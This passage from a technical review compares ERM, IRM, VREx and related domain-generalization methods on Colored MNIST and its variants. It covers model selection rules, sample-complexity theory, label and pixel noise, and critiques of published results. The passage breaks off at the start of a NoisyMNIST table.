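When models are selected on the test environment, IRM beats ERM by 35 points and comes within 2 points of its original score. Under either of the other selection rules, both methods score the same as a classifier that uses only colour would. The higher scores for CORAL and MMD in the middle column have standard errors of 7 and 10 points, so they probably reflect a few lucky model choices.

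In the last column, MMD scores 50.2% with a standard error of only 0.3 points, and a constant prediction would score 50%. This suggests that MMD's apparent gain in the previous section's average scores came from a penalty strong enough to stop the network using either feature. The label-conditional CDANN beats DANN by 11 points, which agrees with the calculation that only label-conditional matching can penalise colour, although CDANN's 40.5% is still below chance.

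The usual DomainBed averages, over all three colour environments, are as follows.

| Average test accuracy | Held-out training data | Held-out training environment | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 52.0% | 34.2% | 58.5% |
| IRM | 51.8% | 36.3% | 70.2% |

VREx was not among the nine methods in this first release. In the averages from Chevalley and colleagues in the previous section, it scored 67.0% under the third rule, 9 points above ERM, and beat ERM by less than half a point under the other two. If VREx scored about 73% in the two easier runs, as ERM and IRM did in the first release, its 67.0% average implies about 55% on reversed colours, which is the same pattern as IRM's.

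### Why held-out training data favour colour

Held-out images from the training environments have the same colour flip rates as the images used for training. A model that classifies by colour is right on 85% of them, and one that classifies by shape is right on 75%. The first rule therefore selects the colour model, which scores 10 points higher.

Selecting settings by accuracy on held-out data affects IRM more than ERM. If some of the 20 settings have a penalty strong enough to suppress colour and others have a weak one, those with a weak penalty score higher on the held-out data. The selected version of IRM therefore behaves like ERM, and the two methods tie. The same rule would also favour ERM over IRM in the original experiment, where ERM was 17 points more accurate in the training environments but 50 points less accurate at test.

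More held-out data would not help, because the preference for colour is a true property of the training environments. The validation accuracy favours shape only if the flip rate in the validation data is above the crossing point of 0.25. If a share $m$ of the validation images came from the reversed environment, the condition would be

$$0.15(1-m)+0.9m>0.25,$$

or $m$ above about 13%.

Selecting by the worst training environment has the same weakness, since colour gives 80% accuracy there and shape 75%. In the VREx experiments, as the penalty weight $\beta$ grew, the network's loss became more even across environments with different flip rates, and its training losses went up. A weight of 100 gave the lowest loss in the worse of the two training environments, so a rule that used this loss would have chosen that weight and missed the more even solutions at higher weights.

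Holding out a whole environment might seem a better test of robustness, but Colored MNIST has only two training environments. Removing one leaves a single environment with nothing to compare it to. The VREx penalty is then always zero, because a single loss has no variance, and IRMv1 gives no penalty to a colour classifier whose confidence matches its accuracy. The best classifier in each remaining environment follows colour, which leads to the following validation scores:

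| Test environment | Training environments | Validation accuracy of colour | Validation accuracy of guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 and 0.2 | 85% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 and 0.9 | 15% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 and 0.9 | 10% | 50% |

In the first row, colour predicts the same label in both training environments, so the rule selects a model that relies on colour. In the other two rows, colour predicts opposite labels in the two training environments. A network that learns to use colour from either environment fails on the other and does worse than a network that has learned nothing.

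DomainBed's scores fit this calculation. Under the second rule, ERM reaches 46% at a test flip rate of 0.1 and 47% at 0.2, and IRM reaches 49% and 50%. With ordinary held-out training data, both methods score 72% to 73% in these two cases. The second rule probably chose settings or early stopping points at which the network had barely learned anything. This also accounts for the low averages of 34.2% and 36.3%, which have little to do with how well either method handles a shift in colour.

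### Does selection on test data count as a leak?

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz consider selection on the test environment an invalid way to benchmark a method, because a real user would not have the data. With unlimited access, a researcher could train on the test environment, which would make the comparison meaningless. *Risk Extrapolation* also calls access to the test environment inappropriate in this setting, and uses only the first rule in its DomainBed experiments with VREx.

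Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz still publish the test-selected scores. They consider incomplete methods useful as stepping stones in research, provided that papers label such scores clearly and limit access to the test data. They allowed each method 20 test-data queries, one per hyperparameter setting, and evaluated every network after the same number of training steps so that nobody could use the test data to decide when to stop. They point out that the resulting scores can be too low as well as too high, because the limit restricts how many settings they can try for each method.

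The main argument for these scores is that they serve a different purpose, which is to test whether any reasonable setting of a method leads the model to rely on shape. ERM had the same 20 queries as IRM and reached only 30.0%, so access to test data cannot explain all of IRM's 65.2%. Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, make a similar argument from theory that ERM is at a disadvantage in some problems however one selects the model.

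Choosing among 20 models also conveys at most $\log_2 20$, or about 4.3, bits of information, which is far too little to teach a network what digits look like. The network has to learn shape from the training images, with the help of the penalty.

However, choosing between colour and shape takes only one bit of information, which a user lacks but could get from very little test data. On ten labelled images with reversed colours, a colour classifier gets one right on average and a shape classifier seven or eight. The chance that the colour classifier does as well or better is below one in a thousand. Someone who can label ten images from the place where the model will be used can therefore legitimately apply the third rule. For anyone else, the 65.2% shows what IRM can learn, but the 10.1% is a better guide to what they would get from ordinary validation.

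As one of several compromises that do not require test data, Krueger and colleagues suggested choosing the hyperparameters that work best across all the environments of another dataset. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz respond that how well this works depends on how similar the two datasets are. *Risk Extrapolation* used a version of the idea in its simulated robot experiments, tuning the methods on one control task and testing them on two others. REx did better than both IRM and ERM on those tasks.

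Another option is to reserve an environment that differs strongly from the rest for validation. Arjovsky and colleagues did this in their simulated regression problems, which had three environments with scale parameters of 0.2, 2 and 5. They chose $\lambda$ using the most extreme one. The equivalent for Colored MNIST would be a third environment with a flip rate above 0.25. At a rate of 0.5, for example, shape would predict the label 25 points more accurately than colour, and the rule would choose shape without using any images with a flip rate of 0.9.

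A selection rule could also use the method's own assumption, for example by choosing the most accurate model among those whose accuracies in the two training environments differ by less than 3 points. This rule would choose shape, which is 75% accurate in both environments, over colour, which is 90% accurate in one and 80% in the other, and over guessing, which is 50% accurate in both. With 5,000 held-out images from each environment, the standard error of the difference is below one point, so the rule could tell colour from shape reliably. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ask the designers of a method to supply this kind of rule. Like VREx, the rule would fail if the labels were noisier in one environment than in the other.

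### What theory predicts for ERM and IRM

Ahuja and colleagues compare the methods by sample complexity, the number of training examples sufficient for a method to come close to its target. Their results depend on the type of shift.

They begin with covariate shift, and assume that every possible input can occur in each environment and that the set of candidate predictors includes the correct one. In this case ERM and IRM have the same target, which is the average label given the whole input. For a set $\mathcal{H}$ of $|\mathcal{H}|$ candidate predictors, ERM comes within $\nu$ of the lowest possible risk, with probability at least $1-\delta$, once the number of examples exceeds

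$$N_{\text{ERM}}=\frac{8L^2}{\nu^2}\log\frac{2|\mathcal{H}|}{\delta}.$$

For IRM the corresponding number is

$$N_{\text{IRM}}=\max\left\{\frac{8L^2}{\nu^2}\log\frac{4|\mathcal{H}|}{\delta},\ \frac{16L'^4}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac{2}{\delta}\right\}.$$

Here $L$ is a bound on the loss, $L'$ is a bound on its gradient with respect to the multiplier $w$, and $\epsilon$ is the largest invariance penalty allowed. IRM's second term does not depend on the number of candidates, so its first term dominates when there are very many. That first term differs from ERM's only by a factor of two inside the logarithm, which makes IRM's number of examples 4% larger with a million candidates and $\delta=0.05$. Both formulas give a sufficient number of examples rather than the smallest possible one, so they show that neither method has a clear advantage but do not prove that the two need equal amounts of data.

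In their second result, Ahuja and colleagues prove that ERM can stay biased, even with unlimited data, when a feature is confounded with the label or anti-causal. A feature is confounded with the label if another variable affects both, and anti-causal if the label affects it, as happens with colour in Colored MNIST.

A small regression example shows how this happens. Let $Y=X_1+\varepsilon$, where the noise $\varepsilon$ has variance 1, and let $X_2=\varepsilon+N$, where $N$ is further noise with variance 1 in the pooled training data. $X_2$ has no effect on $Y$, but it reveals part of $\varepsilon$. ERM gives it a weight of 0.5, which halves the mean squared error from 1 to 0.5. More data only make the estimate of this weight more precise. If the variance of $N$ is $s$ at test, the error becomes

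$$0.25+0.25s.$$

A predictor that uses only $X_1$ has an error of 1 whatever the value of $s$. ERM has a lower error when $s$ is below 3 and a higher error above that, so here too the invariant predictor does better only when the test environment has shifted far enough.

For linear models with such features, Ahuja and colleagues prove that

$$N=\frac{16L'^4}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac{2|\mathcal{H}|}{\delta}$$

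examples are enough for IRM's weights to lie within a distance of $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ from the ideal invariant weights, with probability at least $1-\delta$. Halving the distance means dividing $\epsilon$ by four, which takes 16 times as many examples. (Ahuja and colleagues later corrected an error in the proof, and report that the main findings did not change.)

The theorem applies to a version of IRM that minimises the risk subject to a strict limit on the penalty, whereas IRMv1 adds the penalty to the loss. Like the theorem of Arjovsky and colleagues, it also requires training environments that differ in many directions. An extension covers labels that are polynomial functions of the causes, but the number of environments it requires grows as $n^p$, where $n$ is the number of inputs and $p$ is the degree of the polynomial. For 20 inputs and degree 2, that is on the order of 400 environments.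 Colored MNIST has two, so the theory suggests what to expect there but doesn't guarantee the result.

### Four versions of Colored MNIST

To test these predictions, Ahuja and colleagues compared the original Colored MNIST with three new variants. The numbers 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 control the colours in all four, with the first two for training and the third for testing. The variants differ in what the colour depends on:

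- In the anti-causal version, which is the original, the colour copies the final label with occasional errors.
- In the confounded version, the colour copies the random flip that turned the digit's true label into its final label. A colour code of 1 usually means that a flip took place.
- The hybrid version chooses between these two mechanisms at random for each image.
- In the covariate-shift version, there is no label noise. Each digit gets a random colour, and a selection step then keeps most of the images whose colour matches the label and discards most of the others. In the test environment the selection works the other way round.

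The training sets ranged from 1,000 to 60,000 images, with ten trials for each size. The table compares the results of these trials with the accuracy of the two simplest strategies. The second and third columns are calculated as in the background section, for pooled training data with equal numbers of images from each environment.

| Version | Shortcut using colour, in training | Shape, in training | Finding at test |
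|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 85% | 100% | IRM and ERM similar |
| Confounded | 85% | 75% | IRM 55%, ERM 30% |
| Anti-causal | 85% | 75% | IRM better |
| Hybrid | depends on the mixture | 75% | IRM better |

These results agree with the theory. IRM did better than ERM in the three versions where the relation between the whole image and the label changes, and neither method was clearly ahead in the version where that relation stays the same. ERM did poorly in those three versions however much training data it had, which supports the claim that its error comes from bias rather than from too few examples.

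IRM's accuracy on the confounded version was only slightly better than guessing. In this version, colour alone carries no information about the label if the two groups of digits are equally common. A model can use colour only in combination with shape, by predicting the label from the digit and reversing that prediction if the colour code is 1. This rule is right on 90% and 80% of images in the two training environments and on 10% at test, the same as colour alone in the original version.

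An ideal ERM classifier would follow the combined rule and score 10% at test. The network scored 30%, so it had probably learned the rule only partly, perhaps because the rule is harder to learn than plain colour. IRM would still ideally ignore colour and score 75%, but it scored 55%. Ahuja and colleagues conclude that spurious correlations caused by a confounder are harder to remove, and that removing them may require more data.

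### Ties that the arithmetic predicts

In the covariate-shift version, counting gives the same prediction as the theorem. Shape predicts the label correctly on every training image and colour on 85%, so following colour when the two conflict would increase a network's training error. An invariance penalty can remove a dependence on colour only if the network has one.

The crossing point also explains other ties. In two of DomainBed's three runs, the pooled colour flip rate in training is above 0.25, so the ideal ERM classifier already follows shape. When the test environment has a flip rate of 0.1, the training rates are 0.2 and 0.9, and the pooled rate is 0.55. When the test environment has a flip rate of 0.2, the pooled rate is 0.5. With selection on held-out training data, ERM scored 72.7% and 73.2% in these runs and IRM scored 72.0% and 73.2%. Neither could have gained much, because a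 classifier that follows shape can reach at most 75%. Averaging these two runs with the reversed one shrinks IRM's lead under the third rule from 35 points to 12.

The same check is useful for other designs. Suppose the images of one class are red and green in a ratio of 60:40 in one training environment and 40:60 in the other, with the ratios swapped for the other class. The colour flip rates are then 0.4 and 0.6, and the pooled rate is 0.5. Colour therefore predicts the class correctly only half the time in the pooled data, even though its reversal between the environments looks like a strong shift. ERM alone would learn shape, provided the network can recognise it.

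A design that trains only on the 60:40 ratio and tests on 40:60 leads to a similar result. Colour matches the label on 60% of the training images, so it is more accurate than shape only if more than 40% of the labels are flipped. Even the accuracy of a classifier that used only colour would fall just from 60% to 40% at test, compared with a fall from 85% to 10% in the standard benchmark. If IRM and ERM tie in an experiment like either of these, the tie is weak evidence about whether IRM can remove a spurious feature, because using one would not have helped ERM in training.

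## Training environments that differ more, and label noise: when ERM learns shape unaided

ERM learns shape without any penalty when colour is the less reliable feature in the pooled training data. Zheng and Teng instead attribute ERM's good results to large differences among the training environments, which they argue help any learner make invariant predictions. If they are right, someone collecting data should look for environments that differ as much as possible, and the choice of training method matters less.

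### The regression example behind the claim

Their argument starts from a regression problem like the one in the section on IRM. The target is $y=\gamma z_1+\text{noise}$, where the noise has variance $b$, and a spurious variable $z_2$ equals $y$ plus further noise of variance $c$. ERM gives $z_2$ a weight of $b/(b+c)$, so it almost ignores $z_2$ when $c$ is much larger than $b$.

With several environments, Zheng and Teng reason that $b$ must stay fixed, so a large total for $c$ requires $c$ to grow from one environment to the next, which is a large shift. But a large total does not require growth, because $c$ could be large and equal in every environment. For pooled data from environments of equal size, the exact weight on $z_2$ is $b/(b+\bar c)$, where $\bar c$ is the mean of $c$, so the spread of $c$ does not affect the weight.

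Zheng and Teng compared a dataset of three environments, where the parameter $e$ is 1, 2 and 3, with one of thirty, where $e$ runs from 1 to 30. ERM came closer to the true model on the second. If the noise in the target has variance 1, as their text states, and $e$ is the standard deviation of the other noise, as in their printed code, then $\bar c$ is 4.7 in the first dataset and 315 in the second, and the weight on the spurious variable falls from 0.18 to 0.003. Thirty identical environments with $c=315$ would also give a weight of 0.003, with no shift among them.

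These assumptions closely reproduce ERM's reported errors on the first dataset. The table gives mean squared errors for the 20 pairs of variables in the printed code.

| | $e=1$ | $e=2$ | $e=3$ | $e=4$ (not in training) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, calculated | 14.2 | 16.1 | 19.2 | 23.5 |
| ERM, reported | 14.7 | 16.3 | 19.4 | 23.3 |
| True model, calculated | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| IRM, reported | 23.3 | 24.4 | 26.9 | 29.4 |

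IRM removed the spurious variables more fully than ERM, but its error was higher in all four environments. Even the true model would have lower error than ERM only when $e$ exceeds about 3.2.

### Why the bounds do not support it

Zheng and Teng also present two theorems. The first assumes clean labels, so that each of $E$ environments has a labelling function that is always right. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, and assumes that this is at most $\alpha$ for every pair of environments. The theorem then claims that for any classifier, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the share of labelling functions that differ from it by $\varepsilon$ or more is at most

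$$(1-\sigma)+\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2E}},\qquad \sigma=\frac{\alpha+\log 2}{\log(E-1)}.$$

A larger $\alpha$ lowers this bound, which is the basis for the claim that a larger shift helps. The second theorem has the same form but allows noisy labels, as long as no input's label is completely ambiguous.

The first theorem requires $E\ge 2e^{\alpha}+1$, so it needs more than three environments for any positive $\alpha$. Colored MNIST has only two training environments. Zheng and Teng acknowledge this and say their experiments test the general argument rather than the theorems.

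The proof also contains an error. It uses Fano's lemma to show that the average probability of error is at least $1-\sigma$. It then applies Hoeffding's inequality, by which an average rarely exceeds its expected value by much, and takes $1-\sigma$ as the expected value, although the true expected value can be higher.

One counterexample is a set of 100 environments whose images differ slightly but whose correct labelling is the same. Since $\alpha$ is only an upper limit on the shift, it can take its largest permitted value, $\log(99/2)\approx3.9$, which makes $\sigma=1$. With $\delta=0.05$, the theorem implies that any classifier differs from at most 12% of the labelling functions, but a classifier that reverses every label differs from all of them.

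According to a separate proposition, ERM finds the invariant predictor if the causal relation is linear and neither the environment nor any hidden variable alters it. The regression example appears to meet this condition, but ERM still gives weight to $z_2$. The proposition would also have to exclude inputs that are effects of the target. The claim therefore rests on the Colored MNIST experiments.

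### Training rates of 0.1 and 0.5

Zheng and Teng trained on flip rates of 0.1 and 0.2 in one version of Colored MNIST, and 0.1 and 0.5 in the other. They used a tenth of MNIST, or about 3,000 images for each training environment, and took every method's hyperparameters from DomainBed without tuning them. They tested IRM both with the multiplier $w$ fixed at 1, as in IRMv1, and with $w$ trained. Their results for "IRM" come from the trained form. RDM matches the whole distribution of losses across environments.

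| Test accuracy | Trained at 0.1 and 0.2, tested at 0.1 | Trained at 0.1 and 0.2, tested at 0.9 | Trained at 0.1 and 0.5, tested at 0.1 | Trained at 0.1 and 0.5, tested at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 83.6% | 28.3% | 76.3% | 49.5% |
| VREx | 83.1% | 28.0% | 74.7% | 49.4% |
| RDM | 81.5% | 33.1% | 70.6% | 54.6% |
| IRM, $w$ trained | 85.2% | 15.2% | 63.8% | 57.4% |
| IRM, $w$ fixed at 1 | 58.2% | 42.8% | 58.3% | 50.1% |
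| ERM on grey images | 64.6% | 64.5% | 64.6% | 64.5% |

Every method scores higher on reversed colours after training at 0.1 and 0.5. ERM and VREx each gain 21 points and stay level with each other. IRM with a trained multiplier gains 42, moving from 13 points below ERM to 8 above it. Its low score in the first version may be due to the untuned settings, since IRM's results depended heavily on model selection in the previous section. IRM with a fixed multiplier stays close to chance throughout, and its gain is within the variation between runs.

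Zheng and Teng give more weight to the fall in accuracy at a test rate of 0.1 than to the rise at 0.9. A model that relies less on colour should lose accuracy where colour helps, and ERM lost 7 points at 0.1.

They also swapped the colours of the test digits, turning red to green and green to red, and recorded the change in accuracy.

| Change in accuracy after the swap (points) | Trained at 0.1 and 0.2, tested at 0.1 | Trained at 0.1 and 0.2, tested at 0.9 | Trained at 0.1 and 0.5, tested at 0.1 | Trained at 0.1 and 0.5, tested at 0.9 |
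|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 54.7 | 56.5 | 32.7 | 27.2 |
| RDM | 48.4 | 51.8 | 20.1 | 19.3 |
| IRM, $w$ trained | 67.2 | 72.4 | 9.9 | 9.6 |
| Colour only (calculated) | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Shape only (calculated) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

By this measure, ERM still relied considerably on colour after training at 0.1 and 0.5, while IRM relied on it very little. Zheng and Teng treat only a change above 25 points as strong reliance on colour, because a quarter of the labels are wrong. The 25-point allowance is unnecessary, since swapping the colours changes neither the labels nor the predictions of a classifier that uses only shape, so its accuracy does not change.

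The swap adds little to the first table, because it turns a flip rate of 0.1 into 0.9. After training at 0.1 and 0.2, ERM scored 28.9% on swapped images from the first test environment and 28.3% on unswapped images from the last. The swap does not change a test rate of 0.5, so the small changes reported there, 3.7 points for ERM and 0.5 for IRM, would be expected even from a model that used only colour.

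### Spread or average?

Raising the second training rate from 0.2 to 0.5 makes the environments differ more, but it also raises the average flip rate past the crossing point of 0.25. With the first rate at 0.1, the average reaches 0.25 when the second rate is 0.4, and ideal ERM should switch from colour to shape at that point. The switch depends only on the average, so it would also happen in two identical environments with the same average.

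Zheng and Teng varied the second rate from 0.2 to 0.55 with the first fixed at 0.1, and fitted a straight line to ERM's accuracy. If $r$ is the second rate, their coefficients give

$$\text{accuracy at }0.9\approx 0.18+0.60\,r,\qquad \text{accuracy at }0.1\approx 0.87-0.21\,r.$$

The very small p-values show that accuracy depends on $r$, but not whether this is due to the difference between the two flip rates or to their average. In this sweep the average is always 0.1 plus half the difference, so no regression on these data could separate the two explanations. Zheng and Teng also compare the coefficients of the two rates and conclude that the second rate has more influence on accuracy at 0.9. But the first rate is 0.1 in every run, so its coefficient cannot be distinguished from an intercept.

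ERM moves gradually from colour to shape, whereas an ideal classifier would switch suddenly. One likely reason is the small training set. The network trained only on grey images reached about 65%, so for a network of this quality, shape is less reliable than colour until the average flip rate reaches 0.35. The average reaches that level when the second rate is 0.6, just beyond the end of the sweep. Some digits are also easier to read than others, and a network can use shape for clear digits and colour for the rest. This would explain why ERM scored 49.5% after training at 0.1 and 0.5, well below the 75% of an ideal shape classifier.

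The fitted lines give some support to the idea that the average is the cause. They cross at a second rate of about 0.85, where the model would be equally accurate in both test environments and so would make no net use of colour. This is close to 0.9, the second rate at which colour becomes uninformative in the pooled data. But the crossing is extrapolated far beyond the highest rate tested, 0.55, and the difference between the training environments also grows as the second rate rises.

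Two further pairs of training rates would separate the explanations.

| Training flip rates | Difference | Average | Colour right in pooled data | Ideal ERM follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 85% | Colour |
| 0.05 and 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 85% | Colour |
| 0.3 and 0.3 | 0 | 0.30 | 70% | Shape |
| 0.1 and 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.30 | 70% | Shape |

The second pair doubles the difference and keeps the average at 0.15. Ideal ERM would not change, but the weight $\beta$ at which VREx starts to prefer shape would fall from 80 to 20. If ERM improved anyway, that would support Zheng and Teng's explanation. The third pair keeps the average of their second dataset and removes the difference. If ERM's score depends on the average rather than the difference, it should again be about 49.5% on reversed colours. Their paper includes neither comparison.

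There is better reason to expect larger differences between environments to help methods that compare them. Choe, Ham and Park (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Invariant Risk Minimization*, extended Colored MNIST in several ways and found that IRMv1 performs better as the spurious correlation varies more widely between training environments. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in theory. It defines separation as a measure of how differently the environments alter the spurious correlations, and argues that this matters more than the number of environments. When the separation is zero, even unlimited data may not identify the invariant features. Recovery becomes possible when the separation is positive and the shifts point in enough different directions. In one type of problem, the number of examples required is inversely proportional to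 the square of the separation, so doubling the separation cuts the number to a quarter. The VREx threshold falls by the same factor in the table's second pair.

### How label noise favours the simpler feature

Label noise also affects which feature ERM learns. In standard Colored MNIST, it makes shape less reliable than colour. Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, describe how noise can also lead ERM to learn a spurious feature even when the invariant one is more reliable.

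Their theory concerns linear classifiers with far more inputs than training examples. A few inputs are invariant, a few are spurious, and the rest are noise that the classifier can use to memorise individual examples. Without label noise, the invariant inputs predict every label correctly, and the spurious inputs agree with a share $\gamma$ of the labels. Random flips then change a share $\eta$ of the labels.

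A classifier based on either kind of input can fit all $n$ training examples if it memorises its exceptions. The number of exceptions is

$$n\eta\ \text{ (invariant)},\qquad n\big(1-\gamma+(2\gamma-1)\eta\big)\ \text{ (spurious)}.$$

The invariant classifier has $n(1-\gamma)(1-2\eta)$ fewer. With 1,000 examples and $\gamma=0.99$, this advantage shrinks as the noise increases:

| Label noise | Exceptions, invariant | Exceptions, spurious | Difference |
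|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 10% | 100 | 108 | 8 |
| 25% | 250 | 255 | 5 |

The difference matters because, among classifiers that fit the data perfectly, gradient descent tends towards the one with the smallest weights, as measured by the sum of their squares. Each memorised example adds roughly a constant amount $C$ to this sum. Qiao and Low assume that the invariant part of a classifier needs larger weights than the spurious part, since cows are harder to recognise than grass. They prove that the spurious classifier has the smaller total when

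$$\lVert w_{\text{inv}}\rVert^2-\lVert w_{\text{spu}}\rVert^2\ \ge\ n(1-\gamma)(1-2\eta)\,C,$$

where $w_{\text{inv}}$ and $w_{\text{spu}}$ are those two parts. More label noise or a stronger spurious correlation makes the right-hand side smaller, so the condition is easier to meet. More data makes it harder to meet. A mixture of both features may have smaller weights still, as Qiao and Low point out, but such a mixture is not invariant either.

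In a simulation with 1,000 examples, $\gamma=0.99$ and 3,000 irrelevant inputs, ERM classified the minority group almost perfectly when the labels were clean. This group contains the examples on which the spurious feature points to the wrong label. As label noise increased, errors rose much more in this group than in the majority. Larger training sets reduced the errors.

The effect disappears with unlimited data. Qiao and Low show that the best possible classifier is then still an optimum of ERM, as long as fewer than half the labels are flipped. In the anti-causal version of Colored MNIST that Ahuja and colleagues tested, ERM still failed with more data. The results differ because colour in that dataset is based on the label after the random flips, so it remains the better predictor at any sample size, whereas in Qiao and Low's model the flips come last and make both features less predictive.

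### Why IRM and VREx memorise less

Qiao and Low trace the resistance of IRMv1 to its gradient. For a single example with label 1 and a predicted logit $\phi$, the IRMv1 gradient equals the ERM gradient multiplied by

$$1+2\lambda\phi\big[s+\phi\,s(1-s)-1\big],$$

where $s$ is the predicted probability of label 1. With $\lambda=100$, this factor is negative for logits between about 0.01 and 1.26, or probabilities between just over 50% and 78%. In that range, an update makes the model less confident in the label, where ERM would make it more confident. Memorising a mislabelled image means crossing this barrier. Qiao and Low suggest that only patterns shared by most of the data can do so. The calculation treats one example in isolation, however. IRMv1 squares the average gradient of an environment, so the force on any one image also depends on the others.

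For VREx with $m$ environments, the factor on environment $e$'s gradient is

$$\frac{1}{m}\big[1+2\lambda(R^e-\bar R)\big],$$

where $\bar R$ is the average loss over environments and $\lambda$ is the penalty weight. Memorising an image lowers the loss only in its own environment. With $\lambda=100$, once that loss is more than 0.005 below the average, the factor turns negative and training starts to undo what the network has learned there.

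A model that completely memorised its training data would still satisfy both penalties, but the argument is that strong penalties make this state hard to reach. When Qiao and Low extended training on Colored MNIST from 5,000 to 20,000 steps at 25% label noise, ERM memorised severely but IRM and VREx still did not.

### Colored MNIST at five noise levels

Qiao and Low then varied the label noise in Colored MNIST, keeping the standard colour flip rates and selecting models using data from the test environment. GroupDRO is a form of robust optimisation.

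| Test accuracy by label noise | 0% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 97.1% | 89.2% | 77.8% | 63.1% | 39.5% |
| GroupDRO | 97.3% | 91.1% | 84.5% | 74.9% | 48.3% |
| VREx | 96.7% | 90.9% | 84.1% | 82.3% | 57.8% |
| IRM | 96.8% | 89.5% | 86.5% | 76.6% | 73.2% |
| Shape read perfectly | 100% | 95% | 90% | 85% | 75% |

With clean labels, ERM learned shape unaided and the methods tied. IRM's lead over ERM grew to 9 points at 10% label noise and 34 points at 25%, though its standard error at 25% was 9 points. CORAL stayed close to ERM, scoring 77.3% at 10% noise and 37.2% at 25%, as expected for a method that matches features without regard to the label.

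Two mechanisms probably contribute to ERM's decline. If colour copies the label after the flips, as in the standard construction, it matches the label on 85% of training images at every noise level. Colour therefore predicts the label better than shape does once label noise exceeds 15%, which can explain ERM's low score at 25% noise without memorisation. At 10% noise, shape is still the better predictor, at 90% against 85%, and ideal ERM would score 90% at test. ERM scored 77.8%, which is better evidence for the finite-sample effect than its score at 25% noise.

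Qiao and Low also measured memorisation as the accuracy on training images whose labels had been flipped. At 25% noise this was 74.5% for ERM, 41.2% for VREx and 26.8% for IRM, and the methods that scored higher had lower test accuracy. But under the standard construction, colour also agrees with 85% of the flipped labels. A classifier that used only colour would therefore score 85% without memorising any images, so the measure cannot separate memorisation from reliance on colour.

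### The advantage disappears on real images

Qiao and Low repeated the comparison on photographs and other pictures, using a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet. Two of the datasets have strong spurious correlations. In Waterbirds+ the background usually matches the type of bird, and in CelebA+ very few of the blond people are men. Scores for these two are worst-group accuracies, and scores for the others are averages over held-out environments.

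| Accuracy at 25% label noise | ERM | IRM | VREx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 39.5% | 73.2% | 57.8% |
| Waterbirds+ | 50.4% | 47.8% | 51.9% |
| CelebA+ | 55.0% | 53.0% | 50.0% |
| PACS | 74.5% | 71.0% | 73.5% |
| VLCS | 71.9% | 70.3% | 71.8% |
| OfficeHome | 54.9% | 53.9% | 53.0% |
| TerraIncognita | 48.5% | 44.4% | 48.9% |

IRM scored below ERM on all six real datasets, and VREx scored above ERM only on Waterbirds+ and TerraIncognita, by small margins. At 10% noise, the best result for an invariance method was on CelebA+, where VREx scored 69.9%, ERM 65.4% and IRM 62.4%.

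Qiao and Low offer several explanations. A pretrained network needs fewer training steps, so it has less time to memorise. On Waterbirds+ at 25% noise, the memorisation measure was 35% for ERM, 39% for IRM and 38% for VREx, so ERM showed no extra memorisation that a penalty could have prevented. The spurious feature may also be harder to learn than the invariant one. A person's gender could be harder to recognise than blond hair, whereas colour in Colored MNIST is very easy to learn.

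The training environments may also be too similar. Qiao and Low built Waterbirds+ by putting a third of the minority images in one environment and two thirds in the other. From the group sizes they report, a rule using only the background would misclassify 3.4% of images in the first environment and 6.6% in the second. The difference is about 3 percentage points (they put it at less than 2), compared with 10 in Colored MNIST. The variance of the two error rates, which VREx penalises, is about a tenth of that in Colored MNIST. The CelebA+ environments are even more similar, with blond men making up 0.6% of one and 1.1% of the other.

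Qiao and Low suggest that varied environments could help ERM on datasets such as PACS, where each environment has its own style. Each style may bring its own spurious correlations, and learning all of them could be harder than learning the one feature that works everywhere. Adding environments would then favour the invariant feature even without a penalty. This is close to Zheng and Teng's claim, but Qiao and Low present it as a hypothesis and do not test it.

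## Pixel noise: how the methods compare with ERM as images degrade

Pixel noise makes the digits harder to read without changing their labels, whereas the colour experiments keep every digit legible and change how a feature relates to the label. In 2023, Li and colleagues trained ERM and 27 other methods or variants on clean and slightly noisy digits, then tested them on much noisier ones. With a small network, VREx and CAD did better than ERM, and their lead at first grew with the noise. With a network about 70 times larger, both did much worse than ERM.

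### NoisyMNIST

NoisyMNIST has eleven versions of MNIST, one for each shift degree from 0 to 10. Degree 0 is clean. Each further degree adds 0.08 to the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise in every pixel, so at degree 10 the standard deviation is 0.8 on a brightness scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Li and colleagues clipped values outside this scale.

Clipping reduces contrast because the noise can only brighten black pixels and darken white ones. At degree 10, the highest, the calculated average brightness is 0.28 for originally black pixels and 0.72 for originally white ones, each with a standard deviation of 0.37. A single pixel therefore does not reliably show whether a stroke passes through it. Averaging nine neighbouring pixels lowers the standard deviation to 0.12, which puts the two averages 3.6 standard deviations apart. Much of the information about the digit therefore survives,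 but a network can use it only if its features combine neighbouring pixels suitably.

The training environments were degrees 0 and 1, with 30,000 images each, of which Li and colleagues held out a fifth for validation. These two environments differed very little and stayed the same while the test images became noisier. Li and colleagues trained three networks from random initial weights: a four-layer convolutional network (CNN) with 0.37 million parameters, EfficientNet-b0 with 5.3 million and ResNet-50 with 25 million. They took the code for every method from DomainBed and trained 20 models per method, varying the initial weights and hyperparameters but keeping the learning rate and batch size fixed. They used no data augmentation, weight decay or dropout.

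The main comparison uses the three models of each method that were most accurate at degree 4. This amounts to selection on the test environment, which favours every method at that degree. The scores at degrees 5 and 6 show how well the chosen models perform with slightly more noise.

### A growing lead in the small network

The comparison includes several methods not yet described. Mixup trains on blends of two images and of their labels, and has no invariance penalty. Spectral decoupling (SD) penalises large outputs. Representation self-challenging (RSC) hides the features a network relies on most, so that the network has to learn others. IB-IRM is IRM with an added penalty that limits how much information the features carry.

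| CNN, test accuracy | Degree 4 | Degree 5 | Degree 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
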